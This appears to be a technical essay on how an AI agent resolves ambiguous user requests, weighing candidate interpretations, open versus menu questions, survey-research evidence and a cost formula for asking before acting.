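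The agent should probably score its candidate interpretations in a single prompt. Filbry and colleagues asked three language models for the probabilities of related events, sometimes in one chat and sometimes in separate ones. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. Such inconsistencies appeared in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and type of test. Within one chat, they fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one in 30 for the smaller Gemma 4 31B. An agent that scores D in one call and F in another may be comparing numbers on different scales.

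Equal weights also make it hard for the agent to stop asking questions. With four readings, each has a probability of 0.25, and none can reach 0.8 until the other three are ruled out. Equal weights work in BED-LLM because the answers eventually leave only one animal that fits. But a language model can nearly always write another reading of "clean up the reports folder" that fits the answers, so the folder agent needs unequal weights or a limit on the number of questions.

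### Old readings as anchors

Both BED-LLM and the program in *Induction and Inquiry* leave earlier suggestions in the prompt. This helps the model avoid repeats and improve on near misses, but it may also keep new suggestions close to old ones. With D in the prompt, the folder agent might get "rename by date" and "rename by client" instead of anything about the documents' contents.

People anchor on early interpretations. When they see 30, 31 and 33 as the first examples of a hidden category, they tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that interpretation after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39, which suggest multiples of three. When 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. The program in *Induction and Inquiry* reproduces both results. People anchor more strongly when they have to do a second task at the same time, and the program matched this when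 it kept 20 hypotheses instead of 70.

This is a success for a model of human thinking, but in an assistant it could mean that early answers keep shaping the list long after later ones have pointed elsewhere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' word-guessing program bases its new guesses on the blocks, not on its earlier guesses. With a larger collection of guesses, it tended to avoid false trails that people got stuck on. A folder agent could do the same by generating part of each batch from the conversation without showing the model its old list.

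### How well reasoning models update

BED-LLM gives the language model small tasks, such as judging a single answer under a single hypothesis, and does the rest of the calculation outside the model. The BED-LLM paper had found that models such as GPT-4o updated their beliefs badly. In 2026, Filbry and colleagues reported that models that reason before they answer no longer have this problem.

The tests used 20 Questions and an invented task in which the model identifies a protein from measurements. With reasoning off, every model soon drifted far from Bayes' rule. With reasoning on, recent open models matched Bayes' rule almost exactly on the simpler protein problems, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent over ten answers in 20 Questions.

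Harder protein problems needed simulation. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a simulation it could not run, then assigned 85% to a protein whose true probability was 26%. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it assigned 0% to each of two proteins whose true probabilities were 16% and 26%. No later measurement could correct that error. With access to Python, it came within 1.5 percentage points of the true probability for all four proteins.

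Filbry and colleagues also compared BED-LLM with a plain prompt. They instructed a reasoning model to list, at each turn, up to ten animals that fit all the answers, to guess if it found three or fewer, and otherwise to ask the most informative of up to ten questions. The prompt did as well as BED-LLM throughout the games and sometimes better. Developers may therefore no longer need a separate program to filter and weight the candidates. They still need to regenerate the candidates, since the prompt has the model write a new list every turn. Filbry and colleagues also recommend keeping an explicit record of the agent's beliefs, so that people can inspect it and the agent stays consistent between conversations.

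These findings are more relevant to whether a model updates its probabilities correctly than to whether its list of candidates includes the right answer. The protein task supplies eight possible proteins, one of which is always right. In 20 Questions, the test compares the model's updates with Bayes' rule applied to the model's own current candidates, so a model could score perfectly even if the target isn't on its list.

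Extended reasoning may not help a model list candidate interpretations. *Induction and Inquiry* uses GPT-4 without it, on the grounds that developers train reasoning models to find one best answer, while a model generating interpretations has to produce many plausible ones. A developer could use one model to propose interpretations and another to check them.

### When the generator keeps missing the same reading

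Prompting again doesn't help if the model misses the same interpretations every time. Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 separate suggestions from a language model after two answers in the celebrity game, and most of them were the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh. Asking for varied batches gives a wider range of suggestions, but only from those the model can produce. *Induction and Inquiry* acknowledges the same limit, that its method can't learn anything the underlying language model doesn't already understand.

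How much regeneration helps depends on how much the conversation raises the model's chance of generating the missing reading. Suppose the model generates F on 1% of draws when it sees only the request. Fifteen independent draws then include F with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%. If the two noes raise the rate to 4% per draw, the probability becomes 46%. The user might also add, "No, the client needs all of them," which shows that someone outside the company will read the reports. If that raises the rate to 30%, the probability becomes 99.5%.

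The history that the agent gives the generator should therefore contain the user's exact words. But it was luck that the user mentioned the client, since the agent had asked whether to delete files and "no" would have been a complete answer. The agent can also look for evidence elsewhere. If it opens a few reports before prompting the model again, it may find the client names in them.

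## When to ask an open-ended question instead

The user who mentioned the client did so by chance, while answering a question about deletion. An agent can seek such details on purpose with an open-ended question, one the user answers in their own words, such as "What would you like done with the reports?" Someone who wants client names removed before sharing the files (F) can then say so, even if the language model would never have generated that reading. A menu of readings A to D (delete duplicates, delete old reports, sort by year, rename) doesn't include what that person wants.

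An agent can let users supply a missing interpretation in three ways.

| Form | Example | What a user with an unlisted intent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What would you like done with the reports?" | Describe the task |
| Menu with a free-text "other" | "Delete duplicates, delete old reports, sort by year, rename, or other (please describe)?" | Notice that no option fits, then describe the task |
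| Draft or plan for correction | "I'll rename the files to one pattern and leave their contents alone. Is that right?" | Notice what is wrong, then describe the task |

The menu and the plan are quicker for users whose intent is on the list, because they can answer with a click or a "yes", while an open question requires every user to write an answer.

The open question's advantage is with users whose intent is not on the list, but expected information gain leaves those users out. At the start, users who want A, B, C and D would each give a different reply to the open question, so it scores 2 bits, the same as the menu. If one open reply in ten is too vague to use, the score falls to 1.8 bits and the agent chooses the menu. Once the user has said no twice and only D is left, the open question scores zero.

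### What people leave out when they choose from a list

Survey researchers have measured how much a list of options changes people's answers. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe experiments in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they most want in a job. Some answered in their own words, and others chose from a card with five options, such as high income and chances for advancement. All but 1% of the people with the card gave one of the five answers, while nearly 60% of those without it gave an answer that was not on the card, such as pleasant work or good working conditions.

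Showing the card also made people more likely to give some of the answers listed on it. Of those who saw the card, 17.2% chose "chances for advancement," but only 1.8% of the others mentioned promotion. The most popular option was important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. With the card, 59.1% chose it, while 21.3% gave a comparable answer without the card.

Schuman and Presser suspected that they had written a bad list, so they made a new one from the open answers and ran the experiment twice more. The new list still covered only 58% of what people said when they had no list. An agent's developer could run into the same problem even after adding every request that past users typed into an "other" box.

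A test after the 2008 US presidential election produced a similar gap. Pollsters asked 744 voters which issue had mattered most to their vote, and asked another 756 to choose from five issues. The table combines figures from Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* and *November 2008 Re-Interview Survey Final Topline* (2008).

| Answer | Asked openly | Read the list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 35% | 58% |
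| Energy | 1% | 6% |
| An issue not on the list | 43% | 8% |
| Don't know | 8% | 2% |

A slightly longer list would not have helped much. The most common unlisted issue was taxes, at 6%, followed by experience and abortion at 4% each. The rest of the 43% was spread over many smaller issues.

If the two groups of voters were alike, only about one in five people with an unlisted issue in mind (8/43) mentioned it after hearing the list. Some of the others may not have minded choosing a listed issue, since a voter who cares about taxes can reasonably choose "the economy". An agent's user is less able to compromise, because renaming the files doesn't remove client names.

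The problem is probably smaller for an agent that displays an "other" box than it was in these experiments, because the Pew interviewers accepted other answers but didn't offer the option. People choose an option more often when the question offers it. When Schuman and Presser asked about two obscure proposed laws, 30% of people gave an opinion if the question didn't offer "no opinion", compared with 10% or fewer if it did.

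An unused "other" box is weak evidence that the list includes the user's intent. Suppose the probability of an unlisted intent is 0.2 before the user sees the menu. If one in five users with an unlisted intent would use the box, a reply that leaves it blank lowers the probability only to 0.17. If half of them would use it, the probability falls to 0.11. A developer's records can also undercount unlisted intents. If 2% of all replies use the box, but only one in five of the people who need it do so, about 10% of users wanted something unlisted.

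Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that well-made closed questions sometimes get more valid answers than open ones. KFF's *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* concludes that open questions show what is at the front of people's minds, while lists collect views on issues that may not be. Similarly, an agent's list of options could remind someone preparing reports for a client that the folder also contains duplicates.

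Schuman and Presser found no strong evidence that open questions are better than closed ones. But they call dropping open questions altogether "a serious mistake" (quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, 2011), partly because surveys would miss new kinds of answer. They also recommend open questions when the possible answers are too many or too complex to present, as they are for most requests to an agent.

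### The break-even point

Suppose the two truthful noes have left D as the only listed reading, but the agent allows a probability k that the user wants something unlisted. It can estimate k from records of past requests. A right action scores 10 points and a wrong one −10. Asking an open question subtracts 1 point for the user's effort, and the reply reveals the intent 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the agent goes ahead with D.

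Acting at once has an expected value of

10(1 − k) − 10k = 10 − 20k.

Asking first has an expected value of

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 20k) − 1 = 9 − 2k.

Asking is better when k is above 1/18, or about 5.6%, because 9 − 2k is then greater than 10 − 20k. At k = 0.2, acting is worth 6 points and asking is worth 8.6. An agent that makes the closed-world assumption sets k to zero, so it compares 10 points for acting with 9 for asking and renames the files.

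The general rule is to ask when

k > c / (s × L),

where c is the cost of the question, s is the chance that the reply reveals the intent, and L is the difference in value between a right action and a wrong one. The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Change from the example | Asking wins when k is above | Points gained by asking at k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 2.6 |
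| A wrong action loses 40 points | 2.2% | 8.0 |
| The reply reveals the intent half the time | 10% | 1.0 |
| The question costs 3 points | 16.7% | 0.6 |
| The question costs 3 points and the reply reveals the intent half the time | 30% | −1.0 |

Most of these thresholds are well below 30%. In database tests by Yin and colleagues, a prompted model missed roughly that share of readings, partly through coding errors. For a vague request with serious consequences, it's hard to justify a k small enough to make acting the better choice.

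If several listed readings are still possible, k in the formula becomes the total probability that the leading reading is wrong. An open question can settle which listed reading is right or reveal an unlisted one.

Showing a plan may be better than asking an open question or acting at once. Suppose reading a plan loses the user half a point, and 60% of users with an unlisted intent would object and explain what they want. Compared with acting at once, showing the plan gains 12k − 0.5 points and asking the open question gains 18k − 1. The agent should then act at once when k is below 4.2%, show the plan when k is between 4.2% and 8.3%, and ask the open question when k is higher.

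The 60% is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If 95% of these users would object and explain, the plan beats the open question at every value of k. A plan should therefore make omissions easy to spot. If the agent writes only "I'll rename the files", the user has to work out what it won't do. Adding "I'll leave their contents alone" makes it clear that the client names will still be in the files.

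The menu does worse once D is the only listed reading left. If showing it subtracts half a point and one in five users with an unlisted intent would use its "other" box, the menu gains 4k − 0.5 points, so it beats acting at once only when k is above 0.125. At k = 0.2, it gains 0.3 points, while the open question gains 2.6. Menus are more useful earlier in the conversation, when they can separate A, B, C and D in one step.

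### Acting first and accepting corrections

When the user can easily undo a mistake, the agent may not need to ask. Suppose a user who sees the renamed files can reverse the change and explain what they wanted, for a total loss of 4 points. L then falls from 20 to 4, and the open-ended question is worthwhile only when k is above 28%. If k is 20%, the agent should rename the files and wait for the user's reaction.

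Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this trade-off into their system, REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning, September 2026). At each turn, it writes five candidate questions. For each question, it simulates one reply per listed reading, updates the probability of each reading after each reply, and estimates how much better its final answer would be. It then subtracts a penalty for long messages and asks the best question only if doing so is worth more than answering now.

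REVOIR was tested on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users. In some conversations the agent's first answer was final, and in others the user could correct it. The comparison system in the table works the same way but is designed to reduce uncertainty rather than improve the answer. Both systems used the small model Llama 3.1 8B with the same word limits. Correctness is scored from 0 to 1.

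| System | Questions | Corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, first answer final | 5.18 | none | 0.550 |
| Information gain, first answer final | 8.18 | none | 0.529 |
| REVOIR, corrections allowed | 2.40 | 1.23 | 0.569 |
| Information gain, corrections allowed | 7.77 | 1.48 | 0.556 |

REVOIR asked less than half as many questions when users could correct it, and its answers were slightly better. The information-gain version hardly changed its behaviour. The differences in correctness are small. When the first answer was final, an agent that sampled 20 replies per turn and chose among them scored 0.564, but it used about three and a half times as much text as REVOIR.

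On cooking tasks for a simulated household user with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

REVOIR's calculation does not allow for an unlisted intent, because its simulated users all hold one of its five readings. It estimates the chance of a correction as

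1 − the weight of the leading reading.

If D has a weight of 0.9, REVOIR predicts a correction 10% of the time. But if 20% of users want something unlisted, the chance that D is wrong is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. A developer could fix this estimate by multiplying D's weight by 1 − k, where k is the share of users who want something unlisted. REVOIR generates new readings after each real reply, so it can recover once the user has described the missing intent. But it undervalues any question or draft that would prompt the user to describe that intent.

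Waiting for corrections also depends on users noticing mistakes, and they may notice fewer than simulated users do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read conversations, imagine themselves as the user, and judge the final answer. The simulated user had rejected 18 of the answers, and people would have accepted 10 of those. About half of the disagreements involved answers that looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant.

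When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email or permanently deleting a file, L stays large and the agent needs to ask first. An action that is easy to undo can also lead to harm that can't be undone. The user can restore the old file names in seconds, but someone who assumes that the agent has cleaned the reports may send them out with the client names still inside.

Developers can't rely on a language model to make these judgements without help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a standard prompt that let it either ask or answer at each step. The model asked very few questions at reasoning settings above low, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer.

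### Open and closed questions asked by language models

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of question. GPT-4 asked each person about their taste in news for five minutes, and a system then predicted which article that person would choose from each of 15 pairs. About 40 people took part in each version. Handa and colleagues took the open-ended version from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Belinda Li and colleagues, 2023) and reported that it had been the best method in that paper for recommending articles.

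When GPT-4 also made the predictions, open-ended questions did far better than questions with two options. But Handa and colleagues' system, OPEN, got the best results using only two-option questions. It used GPT-4 to list ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, then chose questions by expected information gain and predicted people's choices with a Bayesian model.

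This result suggests that a closed list can work very well when its features cover the subject. It doesn't show that closed questions are inherently better, because the stronger predictor, the Bayesian model, couldn't use open-ended replies. The list of ten features also stayed fixed throughout each conversation. Handa and colleagues suggest letting it grow when the model's uncertainty increases, which would make the method more like regeneration.

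People complained that GPT-4's open-ended questions were repetitive, and one wrote that the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'" and missed much of what they had told it. An open question helps only if the agent takes in the whole reply and adds it to its candidate interpretations.

Another of their findings supports showing users a draft. People who answered GPT-4's two-option questions felt at first that the questions had covered their preferences well, but their ratings dropped significantly after they saw the real articles. People may therefore not notice what an agent has failed to ask until they see something concrete.

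### Effort, vague replies and undecided users

The main objection to open questions is that they take effort to answer. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reviews 92 open questions from its online surveys. People skipped them about 18% of the time on average, compared with 1–2% for closed questions.

Skip rates vary widely around the average, depending mostly on how much thought a question needs. Only 3% of Democrats and people who leaned Democratic skipped a question about their choice for the 2020 presidential nomination, but 52% of people skipped one asking for further measures to reduce inequality between Black and white Americans. "What would you like done with the reports?" should be relatively easy for a user who already knows. "How should I organise this folder?" is harder because it asks the user to design a solution.

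Some researchers also worry that open questions measure how well people express themselves rather than what they think. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone answered the open questions in a series of US political surveys, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer. A person who has just asked an agent for help probably cares more about the answer than a survey respondent does. Participants in Handa and colleagues' experiment also found open-ended questions about as mentally demanding as the other kinds.

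Vague replies are harder to avoid. A user who writes "Just make it tidy" has made the effort to reply without helping the agent. Such replies lower s in the break-even formula, which raises the threshold for asking. But a vague answer can still lead to a better menu of options. If the user writes "It needs to be ready for Thursday's meeting", the agent can offer options that suit a meeting.

Some users can't say what they want because they haven't decided or have never put it into words. Handa and colleagues asked people to rank the ten news features by importance, and these rankings predicted their choices poorly. A menu may help an undecided user, but it can also create a preference, as it did with the people who gave opinions on laws they had probably never heard of. A draft is safer if the agent works on a copy. The user can look at three cleaned-up reports and point out that the client's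 name is still on page two.

An agent should ask an open question first, before the user has seen any of its candidate interpretations, and then offer a menu to settle whatever is still unclear. According to Pew Research Center's guidance on writing questions, people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to bring up the same ideas in an open one. An agent that asks about deletion, folders and renaming before it asks "Anything else?" may therefore get another answer about managing files.

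Schuman and Presser warn that an open question can also constrain replies in ways its writer didn't intend. For example, the wording "What should I do with the files?" may lead the user to name a file operation, while "What are you getting the reports ready for?" may lead them to mention the client.
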